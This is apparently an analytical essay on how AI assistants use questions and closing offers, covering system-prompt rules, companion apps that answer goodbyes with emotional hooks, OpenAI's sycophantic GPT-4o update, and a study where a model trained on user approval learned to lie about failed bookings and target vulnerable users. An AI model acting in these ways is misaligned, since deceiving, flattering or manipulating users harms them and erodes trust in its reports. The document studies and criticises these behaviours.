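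When a user asks how much medicine to give a child, Claude reverses its usual order and asks for the child's age and weight before answering. Anthropic's reason is that a small dosing error can cause real harm to infants and toddlers. The questions are also easy to answer, because parents usually know their child's age and, at least roughly, weight. The rule doesn't apply to healthcare professionals asking for work, and for a prescribed medicine Claude defers to the dose on the prescription label.

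In several prompts, Anthropic tells Claude not to ask people in a mental health crisis "safety assessment questions", presumably meaning questions that gauge how much danger a person is in. Claude should instead express concern directly and offer to provide resources. Anthropic went further in the February prompt for Sonnet 4.6, which required Claude to offer crisis resources immediately instead of asking for clarification, and to avoid questions that "might pull the person deeper".

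The rule against safety assessment questions was in the Opus 5 prompt by October 30, but not in the July version, which appears in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026). The prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also lack the rule.

When a user shows signs of disordered eating, the two Fable prompts recommend that Claude repeat what the user has said and ask what connections they see. Claude shouldn't attribute the eating to a trauma or a relationship that the user hasn't mentioned. This is a sensible precaution, because the user might accept an explanation that Claude had made up.

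The November prompt for Opus 5 also covers users who want help deciding how to vote. If they haven't said what they care about, Claude gives a short, neutral summary and then asks what matters most to them.

The Opus 5 prompt also contains the broadest encouragement to ask. Since July, it has described Claude as curious and as asking "specific and relevant questions" in conversation. A few paragraphs later, it repeats that Claude "doesn't always ask questions" and should avoid more than one per reply. These instructions are compatible, but Claude has to decide when a question is relevant. A user who describes a bad week at work may welcome a question, but one who wants a finished email probably won't.

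### Rules against prolonging a conversation

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, it added a rule that if users indicate they are ready to end the conversation, Claude should respect this and not ask them to stay or "try to elicit another turn". Willison took the rule as an attempt to make Claude "less pushy". It was still in the November prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.

The rule covers few conversations, however, because many people probably leave without telling the assistant. Closing offers also usually come at the end of a finished task, before the user has given any sign of leaving.

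In a broader paragraph included in some prompts, Anthropic wrote that Claude doesn't want to foster over-reliance or "encourage continued engagement with Claude". Anthropic told Claude never to thank people merely for reaching out, ask them to keep talking, or say it wanted them to continue, and to avoid repeating that it was willing to talk.

This paragraph was in the Fable 5 prompt of June 2026 but not in the Fable 5.1 prompt of September 1. Anthropic published no reason for the change. Willison (2026) drew attention to it in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, with a summary of the differences that he had an OpenAI model write.

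The table shows which rules each prompt contained in 2026.

| Prompt | At most one question per reply | Attempt an answer before asking | Let a departing user go | Don't encourage continued engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, February 17 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opus 4.7, April 16 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opus 4.8, May 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5, June 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
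| Opus 5, July 24 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fable 5.1, September 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opus 4.7, November 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opus 5, November 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

September was less of a turning point than the two Fable prompts alone suggest, because Anthropic had already left the paragraph out for Opus 4.7 in April, used it again for Opus 4.8 in May, and left it out for Opus 5 in July.

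One possible explanation is that newer models behave well without the paragraph. In April, Willison suggested the same about a rule against words such as "genuinely" and "honestly", which Anthropic had removed for Opus 4.7. But a similar rule was back in the Opus 4.8 prompt six weeks later. Anthropic seems to add and remove such rules as each model's faults become clear, so a missing rule is only weak evidence that Anthropic has solved the problem for good.

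Anthropic may also want fewer rules in general. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes an employee, Tariq Shihipar, saying that the Fable generation of models works better with a smaller prompt. But the Fable 5.1 prompt gained several long paragraphs about song lyrics and copyrighted characters, so saving space can't be the whole explanation.

The paragraph may also have moved to a part of the prompt that Anthropic doesn't publish. Fable 5's prompt had allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user, a permission that also disappeared in September. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described detailed rules for ending conversations and attributed them to a separate block of instructions. A model's account of its own prompt isn't fully reliable, but this one suggests that a rule can remain in use after it leaves the published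 text.

The removal by itself is poor evidence for the more worrying possibility that Anthropic wants people to use Claude more, because the company kept the rule about users who are leaving. In the version of its constitution published in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic also writes that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. People return to such a person because they benefit from it, not because they feel compelled. Anthropic also accepts reliance on Claude if the user would endorse it on reflection.

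The removal probably affects emotional conversations more than others. The paragraph was at the end of a section on wellbeing, after the rules about crises and self-harm, and thanking someone for "reaching out" suits emotional conversations. A lonely user who talks to Claude every evening is therefore more likely to notice the difference than someone who wants an email written.

Another passage in the Fable 5.1 prompt could matter more for everyday tasks. It allows Claude to spread an answer over several turns and to mention that it "has more to add". Shorter answers are easier to read and better for users who want only the main point. But the passage may also encourage closing offers, since saying there is more invites the user to ask for it.

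### OpenAI's aims and ChatGPT's closing offers

OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec encourages clarifying questions in live chat, along with questions about whether the user wants more detail. It discourages both when a program receives the reply, since there may be nobody to answer.

When the assistant acts as an agent, OpenAI expects it to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects and keeping irreversible actions to a minimum. This guidance fits the calculation of when to ask better than Anthropic's April section does, because it accounts for how much damage a wrong guess could cause.

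OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company added a section called "No other objectives" in September 2025, which bears on questions that keep people talking. The section limits the assistant to the goals in its instructions, so the assistant shouldn't pursue something like revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own. OpenAI also says there that it intends to optimize replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

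OpenAI promises only to avoid optimizing for "non-beneficial" time, so it can still consider how long people stay without breaking that promise. An offer to prepare a user for their manager's objections would be acceptable if it helped. But someone has to decide which extra minutes are beneficial, and a user who accepts an offer hasn't necessarily benefited from it.

In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. Its examples cover emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. OpenAI gave the section its highest level of authority, so neither developers nor users can override it. The section partly overlaps with the paragraph that Anthropic removed from Fable's prompt, but it has little to do with an assistant offering to make an email firmer.

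OpenAI has dealt with closing offers mainly by updating its models. The March 16 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, was meant to improve its "follow-up tone" and reduce "teaser-style phrasing". One of OpenAI's examples was "If you want…". Two others, "You'll never believe…" and a promise to reveal "three things", hold back information to make the user ask for it. But "If you want…" can introduce an ordinary offer, so OpenAI apparently considered even this phrase overused.

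OpenAI doesn't explain in the notes how it made the change or how large it was. The company may have retrained the model or edited its system prompt, as it did in January to give GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational personality. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the prompt.

In May, OpenAI replaced the model. Its announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), says the new default "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions". The announcement gives precise figures for accuracy, including 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes topics, but none for questions. It also compares the old and new models' replies to two requests, but none of those replies ends with a question. The claim may well be true, but OpenAI published little to support it. The announcement also doesn't explain what makes a question unnecessary, so the model could be making fewer closing offers, asking fewer clarifying questions,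 or both.

OpenAI has also tried to make some questions unnecessary by letting GPT-5.5 Instant use past chats, files and a connected Gmail account. In one of the company's examples, a user asks which new tea place to try. The old model suggests several places in San Francisco, while the new one recommends places similar to a tea house the user often visits. The assistant doesn't need to ask about the user's taste, but it has to rely on personal information that may be out of date. Users can see some of the information behind a reply and delete or correct it.

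GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model released in March for harder tasks, can show a plan before it answers. The user can correct the plan while the model is still working. This is much like stating an assumption, although a user who isn't watching will miss the chance to step in.

These changes haven't ended the complaints. The teacher who described "forced follow-up suggestions" was writing about GPT-5.6, which came out in July, after both the March update and the May release. One complaint isn't enough to tell whether the habit became more or less common.

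Users can try to change the habit. ChatGPT has a setting for follow-up suggestions, but the TechRadar writer who turned it off kept getting closing offers at first. Perhaps the setting controls suggestions the app displays, while the model writes the offers as part of its reply. OpenAI also lets users choose ChatGPT's style and tone and adjust its warmth and use of emoji.

Claude's users can write their own preferences about tone and formatting. A written preference, such as "Don't offer more work unless I have missed something important," can be more exact than a switch, but it may be less dependable because the model has to interpret it every time.

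### What a written rule can and can't fix

Written rules can change an assistant's behavior. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, a one-line note about whether the user was free or busy more than doubled the number of questions Claude asked. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in its app, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt.

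Rules work best when it is easy to tell whether the assistant has followed them. It is easy to check whether a reply has more than one question or whether Claude asked for a child's age and weight, but much harder to check whether a question was worth asking.

A test by Willison shows the difficulty. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognizes the character as Sonic, declines to draw him, and makes a banner with a skateboarding axolotl instead, without asking the parent a question.

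Willison sent Fable 5.1 the same request. The model copied the example almost word for word, including the axolotl, and produced the banner. It then added a closing offer that wasn't in the example, which began "Want me to swap in his name or age" and also suggested new colors to suit the party. This was a single attempt, so it doesn't show how often Fable 5.1 adds such offers. Another example in the same prompt ends with a question about a book cover's title, which may have encouraged the offer.

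The offer broke none of the published rules. Claude had attempted the task before asking, and the parent hadn't tried to leave. The old limit of one question per reply wouldn't have prevented it either, because the offer proposed three changes in a single question. The paragraph that Anthropic removed might have discouraged it, but Claude was offering to improve a banner, not asking the parent to keep talking.

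The offer was also fairly good, because many parents would like their son's name on his birthday banner and Claude couldn't have known the name. If Claude had been strictly banned from ending with an offer, the parent would have had to think of adding the name themselves. The suggestion about colors is less useful, since a parent who dislikes the colors can just ask for others.

Banning particular phrases has a different problem, which is that a model can make the same offer in other words, such as "Want me to…" instead of "If you want…", which was on OpenAI's list. A company could keep adding phrases, but a longer list would also block useful offers that start the same way.

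Fixed rules also need exceptions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* explains that the company used to tell Claude Code to write no comments in its code by default. This was wrong for some requests, and Anthropic now prefers to let Claude use judgment. The rule about attempting an answer first has the same weakness. It works for most requests but could be dangerous for a question about a child's medicine. Anthropic wrote a separate rule for that case, but it can't write one for every situation in which a guess might cause harm.

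The alternative is a general rule, such as "Ask only if the answer is likely to improve the result enough to be worth the user's time." This is the right principle, but to follow it, the model has to estimate what the user wants and how serious a mistake would be. Many of the models in the earlier studies did this badly.

A company that relies on judgment therefore depends more on its training, and training can work against its written aims. OpenAI lists four reasons why its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training may lag behind the document, may accidentally teach the wrong behavior, can't cover every situation, and may carry over to new situations in unintended ways. Models could easily have learned to make closing offers by accident. If raters slightly prefer replies that end with an offer, a model will learn to make offers even though no written rule requires them.

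Companies also keep changing their models and rules. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, describes how prompt writers must adapt to changing models and products. A rule that corrects one model's habit may be unnecessary for the next model, or may make it ask too few questions. To find out, a company has to test each new model with and without the rule.

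## Questions and offers that prolong a conversation

When an assistant ends a response by offering to do more, the conversation gets longer if the user accepts, whether or not the extra work is useful. For example, if the assistant's first draft of an email about a deadline was already right, a user who accepts its offer of a firmer version spends more time without getting a better email.

### Why people answer

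Ignoring a question is rude in most conversations. Some people also feel obliged to answer software, so closing the app can feel like walking away from someone who is waiting.

Some closing questions hold back part of the answer. For example, an assistant could end with "There's one phrase in this email that managers often dislike. Want to know which?" The user then has to send another message to get something that belonged in the first reply.

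A closing offer can also give the user a goal they didn't have. Because "yes" is an easy reply, they may accept work they would never have requested.

### The case for closing offers

A chat window usually has no menu of things to try, so a newcomer may not know that the assistant can predict a manager's objections or help rehearse the conversation. They can learn this from a relevant offer at the end of a reply. The offer also saves them from phrasing the next request, which is hard for someone who doesn't know what to ask for or is writing in a second language. A good human assistant who saw a likely problem would mention it too.

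Offers also take little of users' time compared with the alternatives. A clarifying question can delay the result, and doing the extra work without asking makes the reply longer for everyone. If an offer takes two seconds to read and saves 30 seconds for the one user in ten who wants the extra work, it saves an average of one second per user. If only one user in 50 wants the work, the offer wastes an average of 1.4 seconds. This may be why some experienced users dislike offers that help newcomers, since they already know what they can ask for.

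On this view, a longer conversation is often a good sign, because people keep talking to an assistant that keeps helping them. This is a strong argument against treating every extra message as evidence of manipulation. But it doesn't justify holding back part of an answer, because the user would have been better off getting all of it at once.

### What users notice

In the interviews for *The Siren Song of LLMs*, 34 people compared pairs of chatbot replies, one with a dark pattern and one without, and said whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive. One of the 11 patterns was interaction padding, which also covers needlessly wordy replies.

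In the padding example, a software engineer has set the assistant to be concise and asks only what is wrong with a loop. Of the 34 participants, 19 noticed the padding, and 31 noticed unrequested product recommendations in another example. One participant called the padded reply "pointless" and a waste of time. Others saw the extra words as thoroughness, or paid little attention to them because the reply contained the right answer.

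People would probably notice padding less often in everyday use, when no researcher is asking them about manipulation. The participants were also all under 30 and used chatbots regularly. The result provides little evidence about closing offers alone, because the researchers describe the padded reply mainly as an overlong explanation.

Across all 11 dark patterns, participants preferred the manipulative reply in 18% of the cases where they had recognized the pattern, often because they found the reply comforting, convenient or fun. A user's preference is therefore an unreliable test of whether a reply is manipulative.

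### Answering a goodbye with a hook

The clearest evidence that a chatbot can keep people talking comes from companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In three collections of chatbot conversations, between 12% and 23% contained a farewell. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so an app can often tell when an engaged user is about to leave.

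The researchers tested six popular apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They repeated this 200 times per app and judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
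| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37% for the first five apps, or 31% with Flourish included. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pressing the user for an answer and hinting at something interesting, as in "By the way I took a selfie today...Do you want to see it?"

Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can simply say goodbye. The other apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extra purchases, so their companies have a reason to keep people talking. But the researchers say they don't know whether the clingy replies come from training, developers' instructions or something else. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, so some of the clingy replies there may come from how a user wrote the character.

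To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

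| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Average further messages | Average further time | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint at something untold | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Physical restraint | "No, you're not going" | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
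| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than the ordinary goodbye did. The hint worked best, apparently because it made them curious. It didn't make them expect to enjoy the conversation more. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a close relationship with the chatbot.

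The effects are modest in absolute terms. Even the hint added only about three messages and 80 seconds. The participants were also leaving a paid session they had been required to attend, so they may have been in less of a hurry than someone with a train to catch.

In much of the extra conversation, people were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote again after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they were going, and in 43% they replied politely. One person, whose companion had just grabbed them by the arm, offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". A company that counted only messages would record these replies as higher engagement.

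The hint is also the tactic a company would be least likely to regret. People who read it recognized it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but were no more inclined to stop using the app or warn others about it. The needy and controlling replies did much worse on both measures. However, the neutral reply was a rather curt "Okay. That's all for now", so the hint might have compared badly with a friendlier goodbye.

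A chatbot that pleads with a user not to leave is very different from an assistant that offers to make an email firmer. Hinting at information without giving it is much closer to what ordinary assistants do. For example, "I can tell you these three things that…", one of the phrases OpenAI set out to reduce in ChatGPT, also withholds information. The experiments suggest that such phrases could prolong a conversation without annoying people enough to drive them away.

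### Friendliness in general-purpose models

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 general-purpose models for six dark patterns, including "user retention". To test for user retention, they gave each model prompts that asked for friendship or emotional support, such as a message from someone who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to. Three LLM judges then decided whether the reply tried to foster a sense of friendship. On a sample of replies, the judges agreed with human labels for this category 81% to 88% of the time.

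| Company | Replies with "user retention" |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41%, Claude 3 Sonnet 54%, Claude 3 Haiku 77%, Claude 3 Opus 84% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 65%, GPT-4 Turbo 75%, GPT-4o 84%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 95% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro 78%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 83%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 91% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B 65%, Mistral 7B 93% |
| Meta | Llama 3 70B 97% |

The average retention score was 77%. These scores are easy to misread because the category doesn't measure closing questions or how long people stay. When someone writes that they could really use a friend, a judge could count a warm reply as retention even though it may be what the person needs. It is more worrying when the model misrepresents what it is, for example by answering as if it were human.

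The scores are also out of date, since companies have replaced all of these models, and Kran and colleagues couldn't test the models with the private system prompts that companies use in their chat products. Claude 3 Opus scored twice as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Anthropic made both, so a company's general attitude to safety can't explain all of the variation.

### How training could teach the habit

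A model could learn to prolong conversations even if nobody at the company wanted it to. Suppose that the reward used in training includes a small bonus for keeping the user in the conversation:

Reward = quality + b · P(the user writes again)

Here b is the size of the bonus and P is a probability. If a closing offer raises that probability by Δp and lowers the quality of the reply by Δq, training favors the offer whenever b · Δp is greater than Δq. For example, with b = 0.5, an offer that raises the probability from 30% to 40% earns an extra 0.05, so training favors it even if it makes the reply 0.04 worse.

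Continued use is also a poor reward because bad replies lead to further messages too. If the email makes the wrong request, the user has to write back to correct it, and simply counting messages would score that correction as a success.

Rewarding approval instead of continued use avoids this problem, because users are unlikely to give a thumbs-up to a draft they know is wrong. But rewarding approval can still encourage closing offers if people like being offered more help, whether or not they need it.

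In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that showed how user approval can distort a model. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

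Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their ratings, preferences and "usage patterns" with those for the old model. The results looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It had no test for sycophancy that could have blocked the release.

This is good evidence that rewarding approval can change a model's manner in ways its developer didn't intend, but only indirect evidence about closing offers, which OpenAI doesn't mention in its account. It also doesn't say which usage patterns it examined. If these included the number of messages, a model that made more closing offers could have looked better in the same kind of test.

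### What models learned from simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effect of approval under controlled conditions. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training. Simulated users talked to the model and rated the conversations. The researchers trained it on the highest- and lowest-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

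In one task, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded. It also learned to ask for more information as if nothing had gone wrong, and to discourage the user from booking with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

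Either question could be reasonable in another conversation. An assistant often needs more details to book a flight, and a traveler may want to know about a storm. Here the questions delayed or prevented the user's discovery of the failure. Someone who read only the question could not tell these cases apart.

The researchers tried to prevent this by having another model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from learning to lie about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead. Similarly, a company that penalized obvious cliffhangers might train its assistant to write less obvious ones.

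The model could also learn to treat some users differently from others. In another task, simulated users discussed personal problems, and 2% of them would reward the model for encouraging harmful behavior. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving the rest appropriate advice. A similar process might teach an assistant to prolong conversations only with lonely users, which could be easy to miss in an average across all users.

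Asking such a model to explain itself may not help. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. If an assistant says it makes closing offers to be helpful, that is therefore weak evidence of why it learned to make them.

All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues deliberately made some of them easy to exploit. They rewarded the model for approval, not continued use, and no conversation in the main experiments was longer than two turns. They tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to make the model noticeably more harmful. The experiments show that rewarding approval can teach a model to use questions against the user, but they don't show that such rewards produced the closing offers in any commercial assistant.

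### Assistants that write first

Some chatbots can start conversations as well as prolong them. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on a Meta project called Omni, which trained chatbots to send people unprompted messages on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025). The chatbots could refer to earlier conversations or ask about topics the person had discussed.

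The Decoder reported that a Meta chatbot could send a follow-up only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days. It could send one follow-up and had to stop if the person didn't respond. This rule removes much of the pressure to answer, since ignoring one message ends the contact.

An unprompted message from an assistant can be useful, for example if the user wanted a reminder to send an email on Monday. But it may interrupt someone who is busy, so an assistant needs a better reason to send a message that only asks how things are going than to end a reply with an offer.

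### What is known about companies' motives

Reported evidence suggests that Omni had a commercial aim. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes guidelines from Alignerr, a company that worked on the training, saying the project would "provide value for users" and help improve "re-engagement and user retention". A Meta spokesperson instead described the benefit to users, telling the press that people could explore their interests and have "more meaningful conversations", according to heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*.

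Meta also has a financial reason to want longer conversations. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in May 2025 that Meta AI would eventually earn money from advertising or subscriptions. That fall, the company announced its first large step towards making AI chats part of its advertising business (Fortune, 2025). *The Siren Song of LLMs* cites reports that other companies have tested "sponsored follow-up questions" in AI search, which are suggested questions that advertisers pay for.

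Critics often go further and claim that companies tune ordinary closing offers to increase engagement. This is plausible, but the evidence above doesn't establish it. OpenAI has acknowledged training on users' ratings and checking usage patterns before a release, but that isn't the same as choosing closing offers because they produce more messages. It has also tried to reduce some of these offers. Direct evidence might be an internal experiment in which a company compared versions with and without closing offers, and kept the offers because people stayed longer.

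The financial incentive to prolong a conversation also depends on how the company earns money. When a subscriber on a fixed monthly fee accepts an offer of a second draft, the company earns nothing extra and pays for the computing, though it may still benefit if the offer makes the subscriber more likely to renew. If the company sells advertising, a longer conversation gives it more chances to show ads and more information about what the user might buy, even if the second draft is useless.

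## Questions that commit a user to a way of seeing things

An unnecessary offer of more work mostly wastes the user's time. A leading question can do more harm, because the user may answer it without noticing the assumption in it. If an assistant asks, "When did you first notice he was manipulating you?", any date the user gives also accepts that he was manipulating them.

A question can take a claim for granted. Linguists call such a claim a *presupposition*. If an assistant writes "He was manipulating you", the user can reply "no, he wasn't". But if it asks "When did you first notice he was manipulating you?", the answers "not until March" and "I didn't notice for years" both accept the claim. To reject it, the user has to object to the question instead of answering it.

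Most presuppositions are harmless. "When did the pain start?" presupposes pain, which is fine if the user has just said their knee hurts. Problems start when the assistant adds a claim of its own or treats the user's suspicion as fact.

### How a frame hardens

A few such questions can strengthen a frame in this way:

1. The assistant asks a question that presupposes something the user hasn't said or isn't sure about.
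2. The user answers it as asked, usually by searching their memory for something that fits.
3. The answer becomes part of the conversation. The model bases its next reply on that text, so it can now treat the presupposition as something the user told it.
4. The next question builds on the answer. To step back, the user has to take back their own words as well as disagree with the assistant.

Suppose the user whose manager moved the deadline wants advice on how to respond as well as an email. The table lists four questions an assistant could ask, each with an alternative that would let the user decide how to see the situation.

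| Turn | Question that builds a frame | What the user's answer adds | Question that leaves the frame open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "When did you first notice that she was undermining you?" | The user remembers that she cut them off in a meeting in March, so the undermining now has a start date. | "Do you know why the date moved?" |
| 2 | "Who else has she done this to?" | A colleague who left last year seemed unhappy with her, so there is now a pattern. | "Did the change affect anyone else on the project?" |
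| 3 | "Why do you think she feels threatened by you?" | The user's last presentation went well, so she now has a motive. | "What are the likeliest reasons for the change?" |
| 4 | "Will you confront her first or go straight to HR?" | The user picks HR, so a scheduling problem has become a formal complaint. | "What would you like to happen with the deadline?" |

After four turns, the user has learned nothing about why the date moved, although everything they said may be true. The first open question might have settled the matter, because the user might know, or could easily find out, that a client had set the date. Even a small change in wording, to "Why did she move the date?", would have ruled out the client by assuming that the decision was hers.

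A user can disagree with the first question in one sentence. By the fourth, disagreeing would mean reconsidering a meeting, a colleague and a motive that the user supplied in answer to the earlier questions.

An assistant that asks the open questions isn't defending the manager. If she moved the date for this user alone and gave no reason, the user's answers to the first two would show that, and the user might still go to HR.

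The user's answers look like evidence, but they are weak evidence because the assistant asked only for things that fit. Suppose there is a 20% chance at the start that the manager is undermining the user. Most people can remember a slight from almost any manager, so say the user would come up with one 90% of the time if she is undermining them and 80% of the time if she isn't. Bayes' rule says how much an answer should change the odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

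New odds = old odds × P(answer | undermining) / P(answer | not undermining)

The starting probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, and each answer multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If the three answers are independent, they raise the probability to only 26%. But if the user treats each answer as three times as likely if she is undermining them as if she isn't, they will end up 87% sure that she is.

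### The psychology of leading questions

The best-known experiments on leading questions are about memory. For *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted" each other. Each student was given only one of the verbs. The average estimate ranged from about 32 miles per hour for "contacted" to 41 for "smashed into".

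In a second experiment, they showed 150 students a film and asked a week later whether the students had seen broken glass. The film showed none. Of the students who had heard "smashed into", 32% said yes, compared with 14% of those who had heard "hit" and 12% of those who hadn't been asked about speed.

Loftus tested the effect of a false presupposition in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975). She showed students a film of a moving car, then asked some of them how fast the car was going when it passed the barn, although the film had no barn. A week later, about 17% of them said they had seen a barn, compared with about 3% of students whose question didn't mention one.

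Psychologists have since found many times that misleading information changes what people report, but they disagree more about why. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued in 1985 that the original memory may be intact, and that people who don't remember a detail accept the questioner's version. For a user talking to an assistant, the result may be much the same whether or not the memory has changed, because the conversation continues from what the user reports.

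The later steps depend more on commitment, meaning that people who have agreed to something small become more willing to agree to something larger. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked women in California to let a team of men spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing their household products. 22% of those asked without warning agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about household soaps three days earlier. In a second experiment, about 17% of people agreed to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front yard. Among those who had first accepted a small sign on the same subject, 76% agreed.

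Later experiments found much weaker effects. A 1983 review by Arthur Beaman and colleagues concluded that the effect was small, and that nearly half of the studies had found no effect or the opposite effect. The studies also tested whether people would agree to requests, such as putting up a yard sign, which is different from coming to believe something about a manager.

The fourth question in the example asks what the user intends to do, and asking this can make them more likely to do it. In a 1980 study, Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society if someone asked them. Nearly half said they would. When someone did ask, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who hadn't made a prediction.

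This effect has shrunk in later research too. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues found in 1987 that asking students whether they expected to vote raised turnout by 25 percentage points, but a much larger replication published in 2003 found no increase. In a 2016 review, Chantelle Wood and colleagues estimated the average effect of such questions at 0.24 standard deviations, which is small. In a 2015 review of health behavior, Angela Rodrigues and colleagues estimated it at 0.09.

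There is good evidence that a presupposition can change what people say, but weaker evidence that a small commitment or a stated intention changes what they do next. None of these experiments tested a series of questions about another person's motives. Such a series could have a stronger effect, because the user has no film to check, or a weaker one, because people know their own manager better than a stranger's car accident.

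### False memories after a chatbot interview

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with chatbots. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. One group went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading, in a survey or in a chat with an "AI police chatbot".

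One misleading question was whether there was a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. One chatbot asked the next question after each answer. The other used a language model that the researchers had instructed to agree with the person's answer and reinforce it. If someone answered yes to the camera question, this second chatbot told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably captured the robbers' vehicle, and praised their attention to detail.

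The table gives the average number of false memories out of a possible five.

| Group | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Chatbot that only asked questions | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot that also confirmed answers | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The survey's misleading questions doubled the number of false memories even without AI. The experiment did not detect a larger effect when a chatbot only asked the questions. When the chatbot also confirmed the answers, it added another 0.48 false memories, nearly as many as the survey had added. People in that group were also about twice as confident in their false memories as people who weren't asked misleading questions, though no more confident in their true ones.

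This fits the idea that a frame becomes more fixed over the course of an exchange. The question introduces the car, the person accepts it when answering, and the reply treats it as established and adds to it. The experiment doesn't show how much each further round strengthens the frame, because every misleading question was about a different detail.

After a week, the people who had talked to the confirming chatbot had about as many false memories as before. The group that was asked no misleading questions made more mistakes than before, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 1.28 to 0.82.

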